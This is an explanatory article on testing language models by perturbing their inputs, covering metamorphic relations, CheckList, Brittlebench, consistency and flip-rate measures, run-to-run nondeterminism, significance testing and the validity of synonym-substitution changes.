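# Testing language models by changing their inputs: noise, names, logic and adversarial text

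## What does it mean to test a language model by changing its input?

In a perturbation test, a researcher changes the input to a language model in a controlled way and checks whether the model responds as it should. The change, or perturbation, can be as small as two swapped letters. The model's answer should change when the perturbation changes the correct answer, and stay the same when it doesn't.

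For this purpose, a language model is a function that takes in text and returns an answer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and the model computes its answer from the sequence of tokens. Two versions of a question that a person would read in the same way can therefore be rather different inputs. Tran explains in *perturber* (2026), which describes a catalogue of 68 kinds of text change from IBM Research, that a typo breaks a familiar word into rarer fragments. Even a doubled space makes the sequence longer.

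Reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, are functions in the same sense, but a tester can compare their intermediate text as well as their final answers. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers, and any measure of instability has to account for this.

### What a stable function would be

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) defines a model M as invariant under a change τ if M(p) ≡ M(τ(p)) for every problem p. Here τ is a change to the problem that leaves every correct solution correct, and ≡ means that the two solutions have the same meaning. For example, reordering the facts in a physics problem, or rewording it from the style of an exam to that of a business report, should not change its solution.

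Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a program that replied "yes" to every question would be perfectly invariant. A stable function ignores what is irrelevant to the answer and responds to what is relevant, across the whole range of inputs that someone claims it can handle. If a company sells a model for analysing social media posts, that range includes misspelt posts and sarcastic ones.

A model can be steadier than another when its input changes and still give worse answers. De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 19 science problems in original and altered forms, and scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, was the steadiest, with a score that changed by less than 0.05 in 79.6% of cases. Hermes-4-70B was that steady in only 50.7% of cases, but its average score was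 0.667, compared with 0.514 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures are rough, because 19 problems is a small sample and similarity to a reference solution is an imprecise measure of correctness.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot show stability

Developers usually judge a model by a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Traditionally, they split one collection of examples in two, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the part they held out. The held-out questions are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training questions and share the same patterns. Suppose that in a collection of reviews, most of those containing the word "not" are negative. A model that treats "not" as a sign of a bad review will do well on both parts of the collection but will misclassify "The food is not poor" as negative.

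McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with similar held-out scores can perform very differently on another test of the same task. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

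The same training had produced different functions that scored nearly the same on the usual test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the relatively successful runs as using syntactic features and the others as using something close to a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. Telling the two groups apart required questions designed so that word overlap would not give the right answer. More held-out questions of the usual kind would not have separated them, because word overlap works about as well as syntax on those questions.

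### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Many programs have no oracle, or have one that is impractical to use. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check in a large network. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest path from x to y must be as long as the shortest path from y to x. So the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two lengths differ, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the true length.

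A metamorphic relation is a required relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (2018), by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, describes how to test a program against such a relation. The tester runs the program on a source input, builds a follow-up input from it, runs the program again, and checks both outputs against the relation, without comparing either output with a correct answer.

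The method can also use tests that a program has already passed to find faults. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty search program that looks for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position six for 25 but fails for either neighbour, 18 or 40, because a coding error makes it skip an element. A later paper, *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004), describes a faulty program for computing sines that gave correct results for the five angles whose sines are well known. When the researchers used ten trigonometric identities to build follow-up inputs from those angles, the program violated between two and seven of the identities at each angle.

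Chen and colleagues point out that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for a program to be correct but may not be sufficient. A program that is wrong in the same way on both inputs still satisfies the relation. Relations also don't have to be equalities. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) gives the example that a web search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing".

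This technique suits language because unlabelled text is plentiful and people who can label it are expensive. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers. Most require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. The researchers ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024, in 561,267 tests. In one test, GPT-4 judged that a statement neither followed from a premise nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it judged that the statement did follow. If the paraphrase kept the meaning, at least one of those judgements must be wrong.

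The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The 18% is not an error rate, because some violations were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing tool used in the experiment, reports a manual check of 937 violations, in which the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

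### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this way of testing familiar to language researchers. It introduced CheckList, a testing method with an open-source tool, and won the award for best overall paper at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

CheckList organises tests in a matrix. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks involve, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (which person "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test. A tester writes tests for each cell where the capability and the test type make sense together. The tests don't require access to the inside of the model, so they work on commercial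 products as well as research systems.

A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy examples with known answers, aimed at one capability. It resembles the unit tests that programmers write for single pieces of code. For example, a model that classifies sentiment should label "I didn't love the food" as negative. Google's commercial model mislabeled 76.4% of the sentences in one such test.

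An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the correct answer, and the model passes if its output stays the same. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. This swap should not change the tweet's sentiment.

In a directional expectation test, the output has to move in a stated direction or to a stated label. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the predicted sentiment must not become more positive. If the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of two questions about the population of England, the model should no longer call them duplicates.

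Invariance and directional expectation tests are metamorphic relations, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled airline tweets. Minimum functionality tests need known answers, which templates supply in bulk. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Two negations, two verbs and three things yield twelve sentences, all negative because each negates a positive verb. The tool also uses RoBERTa, a language model descended from BERT, to generate candidate words for a slot. For "I really … the flight", the candidates include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts by sentiment.

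Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. For sentiment analysis, they tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on a benchmark of film reviews. For detecting duplicate questions from the website Quora, they tested BERT and RoBERTa, both of which scored about 91%, above the human score. For machine comprehension (answering questions about a passage), they tested a larger BERT. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed in some of the tests.

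| Test | Task | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo: swap two neighbouring characters | Sentiment | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Typo: swap two neighbouring characters | Duplicate questions | – | – | – | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Replace a person's name | Sentiment | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a location | Sentiment | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
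| Negation: "The food is not poor." | Sentiment | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Sentiment | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Symmetry: exchange the two questions | Duplicate questions | – | – | – | 4.4 | 2.2 |

These failure rates come from systems of 2019 and 2020 and don't show how often a current model fails. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose tests with high failure rates for their published sentiment table, so its average would overstate how fragile even those systems were. But they counted an invariance failure only when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which leaves out the smallest changes.

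What has lasted is the contrast between these results and the benchmark scores. BERT classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences containing a negation correctly, yet it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences with a negation at the end. Its training had evidently taught it something about negation in film reviews that did not carry over to plain sentences about planes. (Some of its other failures are less telling. BERT and RoBERTa did very badly on neutral sentences, but their training data had no neutral label.)

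The larger BERT scored 93.2 out of 100 on its comprehension benchmark, where the score measures overlap with the reference answers, but it failed every case of a test with negated questions. For example, given a passage stating that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered "Mark" to the question "Who is not an actor?" Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?", it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not a doctor and the man was, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. The doctor and secretary sentences have identical grammar, so the differences in error rates must come from the names and the occupations.

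Ribeiro and colleagues also asked whether other people could find such failures. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table, which the team already tested with public benchmarks, its own test sets and customer reports. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some were new to the researchers, such as tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and of implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

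The second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing were split into three equal groups and given two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions, writing only minimum functionality tests. One group had no guidance, one had the list of capabilities, and one had both the list and the templates. On average, the unguided participants wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those with the list wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those with both wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. Most of the gain seems to have come from the list. Templates mostly increased the number of examples per test, which was about 198 with them and five to seven without. Each group had only six people, and the participants rated their own findings, although a separate rater gave nearly the same totals.

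*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that other researchers have since applied the method to hate speech detection, clinical text and a dozen varied languages. It also notes that templates are laborious to design and that testing one capability at a time reveals little about how capabilities interact.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model can respond wrongly to a changed input in two opposite ways. One is over-sensitivity, which means changing the answer when it should stay the same. For example, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in "I want you guys to be the first to fly to Cuba" doesn't change the sentiment, so a model that scores the two versions differently is over-sensitive.

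Over-stability is giving the same answer when a change to the input should change it. A model is over-stable if, for example, it labels "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicate questions. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT failed on 98.0% of such before-and-after pairs and RoBERTa on 34.4%.

One model can have both faults. When judging whether two questions were duplicates, BERT changed its answer because of typos but kept the same answer when "after" became "before". Correcting one fault can also worsen the other, since a model that is less sensitive to small differences in wording will miss some that matter.

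Different perturbations reveal different faults. Typos and other noise, rewording, reformatting and most name swaps do not change the correct answer, so they can expose over-sensitivity. Over-stability shows up most directly under answer-changing edits, which are small changes that make a different answer correct. Contrast sets are collections of test questions with edits of this kind. Logical reformulations, such as negating a question or reversing a comparison, determine how the answers to several questions must fit together, and a model can get this wrong through either fault. An adversary can search for whichever change makes a model fail, while the other methods apply changes without regard to the model's response.

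## How is instability measured, and how is it told apart from chance?

The usual measure of instability is the accuracy drop, which is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the changed ones. It can greatly understate instability, because answers that go from wrong to right cancel out answers that go from right to wrong.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests models that find the right place to click on a screen. Changing the screens' style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), but 378 got worse and 320 got better, so the net change in accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Tran describes a similar case with text, in which swapping in easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged.

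The flip rate measures these changes directly, as the share of questions that a model gets right in one form and wrong in the other. It doesn't show the direction of the changes or whether the answers that stayed the same were right. It also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Some studies count only right-to-wrong changes, which for the restyled screens would give 8.1% instead of 14.9%.

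Consistency is the share of questions on which the answers agree, whether or not they are correct. For yes/no questions, it equals one minus the flip rate. With more than two options, it can be lower than that, because two different wrong answers disagree but don't count as a flip.

Robust correctness is the share of questions that a model gets right in every tested form. A low value can come from ignorance or instability, which can't be distinguished by this number alone. Adding forms can lower the value but never raise it, so a figure from a study with three forms is not comparable with one from a study with fifteen.

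Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single form. If a model fails a different quarter of the questions in each of four forms, its worst-case accuracy is 75%, but its robust correctness is zero because it fails every question in one of the forms. Worst-case accuracy is the minimum of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too low by chance, especially when there are many forms.

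### Sorting the pairs

When there are two forms, all of these measures come from one simple count. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sort the pairs of answers into three groups. R is the share with both answers right, D is the share with both wrong, and U is the share with exactly one right. For yes/no questions:

- R + D + U = 1
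- mean accuracy = R + U/2
- consistency = R + D

U counts for half in the mean accuracy because each of those pairs contains one right answer out of two.

For example, a model tested on 100 pairs might be right in both forms on 60, wrong in both on 10, right only in the original form on 15, and right only in the changed form on 15. Its accuracy is 75% in each form, so the accuracy drop is zero. But 30 pairs flip, so consistency is 70%, and robust correctness is 60%.

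A researcher could not have learned this from the two accuracies alone. If a model scores 75% in each form, R can be anything from 50% to 75%, and the flip rate anything from zero to 50%. The flip rate alone is not enough either, since a rate of 30% is compatible with R = 70% and D = 0, or with R = 0 and D = 70%. Calculating all three numbers requires the matched pairs and the correct answers.

Jiang and Zhai found that a real model behaved much like the invented one on questions about the order of people in a line. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original questions and 72.0% on equivalent ones, but 32.9% of the pairs flipped.

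### Agreement by default

If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has R = 50%, D = 50% and U = 0. A model that answers "yes" most of the time will also often give matching answers, even if its answers don't depend on the question.

Jiang and Zhai correct for this by working out how much agreement to expect from unrelated answers. If a model says "yes" at a rate q, two unrelated answers are both "yes" with probability q² and both "no" with probability (1 − q)². The expected agreement e is the sum of the two. If c is the observed consistency, the corrected value is

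κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the model's overall rates of "yes" and "no" answers would produce by chance. Suppose the 100 pairs above are yes/no questions and the model answers "yes" half the time. Then e is 0.5 and κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. If it answers "yes" 70% of the time, e rises to 0.58 and κ falls to about 0.29. For the model that always answers "yes", e is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so κ is undefined.

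Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the same answer on 57.3% of Jiang and Zhai's pairs, but its average κ was 0.00, which means that on average its answers agreed no more than expected by chance. κ measures only agreement, however. If the correct answers are evenly split, a model that gets every question wrong in both forms has a κ of 1, so κ has to be reported alongside R.

### Brittlebench

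Most studies use more than two forms, and then a researcher may want to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the way they are put. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project from Meta, developed a method for this and applied it to eight models. They used 15 answer-preserving changes in four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted function words such as "of", split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of up to ten spaces at random points.
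- **Prompt padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- **Prompt augmentation:** an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Some of these changes are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

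Romanou and colleagues tested eight models. These were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six open-weight models, three from Meta's Llama 3 series and three from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so their results may not describe it at higher settings. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They also tested two of the open-weight models on writing code and school mathematics.

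#### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly in a given form, and 0 if it doesn't. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here D stands for the question and P for the form. The first part, the item part, measures how much the questions differ in their average score over all their forms. It is large if the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second part, the prompt part, measures how much a question's score varies between its forms, averaged over all questions.

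An example with two questions in four forms shows how it works.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 | Form 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The question averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall average, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of the variances within each question, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The two parts add up to the total of 0.1875. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the prompt part's share of the total, which here is two thirds.

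With only two forms, the prompt part is U/4, because a flipped pair has a variance of 0.25 and any other pair has none. For the 100 pairs above, the prompt part is 0.075 out of a total variance of 0.1875, or 40%.

The prompt share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than about 25% for the two commercial ones. A share of one half doesn't mean that half of the answers are unstable. A very accurate model can have a high share because there is little other variation in its results. For example, if a model answers 96% of questions correctly in both forms and the other 4% correctly in only one form, its accuracy is 98% and its total variance is only 0.0196, but its prompt share is 51%.

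Romanou and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominated on the other four benchmarks. They suggest that many models have already mastered the content of those two benchmarks, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to a question's form. That is plausible for MMLU. But GPQA's questions are much harder, and weaker models may be guessing, which would also make their answers change from one form to the next.

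#### Drops and rankings

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the six unchanged benchmarks and how many percentage points it lost. Each loss is for the worst change in the group, not the group's average.

| Model | Unchanged accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
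| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Measuring instability by the worst change gives a considerably larger figure than averaging over all the changes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from runs of extra spaces, but an average of 3.2 points over the six word-level changes. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points from typos and an average of 5.5 over the same six changes. Padding Claude's prompts with spaces or line breaks raised its accuracy slightly.

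Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss in the table, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Its accuracy fell to 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and it scored 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no readable choice.

GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Even spaces around punctuation had this effect, though they lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such a uniform loss might have some cause other than the changes themselves. Running the unchanged questions a second time would help to settle this, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

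They also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change to the input, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. Tran describes this figure as the reversal of two models, but it includes any change in the order of the six. Many of these reorderings were small. When two neighbours among six models swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for adding spaces around punctuation, only slightly lower than for a single swap, but 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Line breaks around a prompt can therefore affect which model appears to be better, whereas for some other input changes the 63% mostly reflects models with similar scores trading places.

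Romanou and colleagues found much larger losses in some further tests. Applying two changes in succession to MMLU questions lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by up to about 45 points, and the loss depended on the order of the changes. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model's reasoning may well have been sound, but it had copied the prompt's broken spacing into its program, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code would not run. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, padding cut the same model's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%.

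#### Why a single run gives an upper bound

In the example, the model got question B right in two of its four forms. Forms 3 and 4 may have caused the errors, or the model may have a 50% chance of getting the question right in any form and have failed on those two by chance. With one run per form, both explanations can produce the same table and the same prompt part of 0.125.

To separate them, a researcher has to run every form several times. The variance then splits into three parts, where R (in this formula only) stands for the run:

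Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The first part is again the difference between questions. The second is the effect of the form after averaging over runs, and the third is the variation between runs of the same form. Romanou and colleagues derive this formula but assume the third part is close to zero. They acknowledge that their prompt part is an upper bound on the effect of the prompts, because it also includes any randomness.

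### Running the same prompt again

How well that assumption holds depends on the model and its settings. The main source of randomness is the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model picks among the likely next tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make its output repeatable.

Even this can fail, because computers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared the output of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it processed the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. The highest-ranked next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them near-ties between the two leading tokens. Nothing changed when the researchers ran the sequences alone a second time, so batching was the cause.

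One changed token can change the rest of a reply. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats. This figure counts differences in wording, but differently worded replies can contain the same answer.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently models answer the same question. Each model answered the questions in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times, and a question counted as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% of questions, and a version trained to follow instructions was consistent on 79%. Three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99%. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B fell to 11%, while Llama 3.3 70B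 was still consistent on 94%.

Llama 3 8B was unstable on almost half of the questions, but its accuracy barely changed between runs. Over the ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, it averaged 59.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A developer who ran the benchmark twice and got nearly the same score might wrongly conclude that the model's answers were repeatable.

Newer models also vary between identical runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two such runs of 14 models on 294 questions, and 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) flipped. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its questions. Two runs give only a rough estimate, since a temporary fault at the provider during one of them would look the same as randomness in the model.

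These rates could explain some reported instability, but not all of it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether models issue the right commands to software tools. When the researchers reran the same prompts, 2.7% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's results changed at least once. The standard deviation of paired differences in its score was 1.1 points between reruns and 16 to 21 points between wordings of the prompt.

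Jiang and Zhai found a smaller gap. They sent each original prompt twice and compared the agreement between the two responses with the agreement between responses to the original and equivalent prompts.

| Model | Agreement, same prompt twice (%) | Agreement, two equivalent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 | 72.5 |
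| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8 | 57.3 |

Every model's answers matched less often when the prompt changed than when it was repeated, so the form of the question had some effect. But GPT-5-mini's answers differed on 32.9% of the equivalent pairs and on 24.9% of the identical ones. Most of its apparent sensitivity to wording would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 12.1% and 3.6%, so most of the differences appeared only when the prompt changed.

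Subtracting the flip rate between reruns of the original from the flip rate between the original and changed forms gives the effect of the change only if both forms are equally random. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p₁ in the original form and p₂ in the changed form. Two runs of the original flip with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two runs of the changed form flip with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). One run of each flips with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from this leaves (p₁ − p₂)².

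For example, let p₁ be 0.9 and p₂ be 0.7. The flip rate between the forms is 34%, and the rerun rates are 18% and 42%, which average 30%. The remainder is 4%, which equals (0.9 − 0.7)². If the researcher had rerun only the original, the remainder would have been 16%, four times the correct figure. A good baseline therefore includes repeated runs of both forms, as Jiang and Zhai recognise. A small remainder can also come from a substantial effect, since here the change lowered the model's chance of being right by 20 percentage points.

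### Tests and intervals

Error comes both from randomness in the model's answers and from the questions, which are only a sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. Collecting more answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Comparing two forms on the same questions can remove much of the data noise, because a question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other. When prediction noise is larger than data noise, paired comparison can allow a tester to detect differences several times smaller.

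McNemar's test is a standard way to do this for right and wrong answers. It ignores the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, and asks whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If b pairs go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, GPT-5-mini had 278 flips in one direction and 314 in the other, which gives 2.07. So there is no good evidence that its accuracy differed between the forms, although a third of its answers flipped. Researchers can use McNemar's test to judge whether an accuracy drop is real, but to show whether answers are stable they still have to report the flip rate and the rerun baseline. Researchers who test many models or many changes also need to adjust the threshold,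 since about one comparison in twenty will pass it by chance even when there is no real difference. Jiang and Zhai use Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pooled results often aren't. The 378 and 320 flips in *GUI-Perturbed* would give a statistic of 4.65, which looks significant, yet the study found no significant net change. Those totals combine several models and ways of asking. If the same screen confuses every model, it adds several flips in the same direction but little more evidence than one flip would.

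Computing intervals over questions avoids this problem. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as that set. Each drawn question keeps all its forms and answers. The researcher recalculates the measure on the sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

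Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks instead of the questions, and the resulting intervals indicate that the results depend quite a lot on the choice of benchmarks. For word-level changes, the interval for the loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5, so GPT-5's larger loss in the table is weak evidence that it is the more fragile of the two.

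Many studies are also too small to detect modest effects. Jiang and Zhai calculate that with 200 pairs, an observed consistency of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs, the margin for their overall figures is about 2.3 points, and they could reliably detect a difference of about 3.7 points between two models tested on the same questions.

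## How do we know that a changed question still has the same answer?

Every invariance test assumes that changing a question in a certain way doesn't change its correct answer. If that assumption is false, the test counts a correct response as a failure. Repeated runs and a large sample can't rule out this error, because they can show that the change made a model's answers flip but not that the new answers are wrong.

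*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its output. A film review praised the filmmakers for delivering "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier, BERT, changed its label from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack on BERT, but many readers would call the new sentence negative too.

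If the correct answer really changes in 14 of 100 supposedly equivalent pairs, a perfect model will fail those 14 pairs, while a model that ignores the edited words will pass them. Invalid pairs therefore reward over-stability. They also distort scores more as the number of altered forms per question grows. Suppose 5% of altered questions are invalid, independently of one another. With 15 altered forms per question, as in Brittlebench, about 54% of questions would have at least one invalid form, and a perfect model's robust correctness would be only about 46%.

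### Meaning, answer and naturalness

A change can keep the meaning of a text, keep the correct answer, or produce something a person might write. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

Morris and colleagues imagine a model that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A change can also alter the meaning but leave the correct label the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) insert "not" into the question "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" This changes the answer to the question, but their model's task was to classify the type of question, and both versions ask for a planet. Other changes keep the label but make the text unnatural. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character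 interaction", which still sounds like praise, but hardly anyone would write it.

An invariance test requires only that the correct answer stay the same. Researchers mostly check that the meaning is unchanged, because this usually keeps the answer the same and the same check works for many tasks. The changed inputs should also read naturally if the test is meant to show how often a model will fail in use. Naturalness can matter to an adversary too, because a phishing email with unnatural wording may get past the spam filter but fail to fool the recipient.

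### Dictionaries and grammar rules

The simplest safeguard is to take replacements from a dictionary of synonyms such as WordNet, which groups English words by sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) shows that a replacement chosen this way can still have the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for a different sense, pushing for something, so a program that ignores senses may write "I highly urge it".

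Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items altered by PWWS, a program that uses WordNet in this way. Only 20.2% of its 26,600 replacements were synonyms for the right sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, often ungrammatical. PWWS replaced more than six words per item on average, so very few items can have contained only proper synonyms.

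The figure shows that PWWS usually failed to keep the exact meaning, but it doesn't measure how often the correct answer changed. It therefore doesn't follow that three quarters of the tests were invalid. The classifier sorted news into world, sports, business and science, and a clumsy synonym will rarely change the correct label in that task. The software that assigned the senses also makes mistakes.

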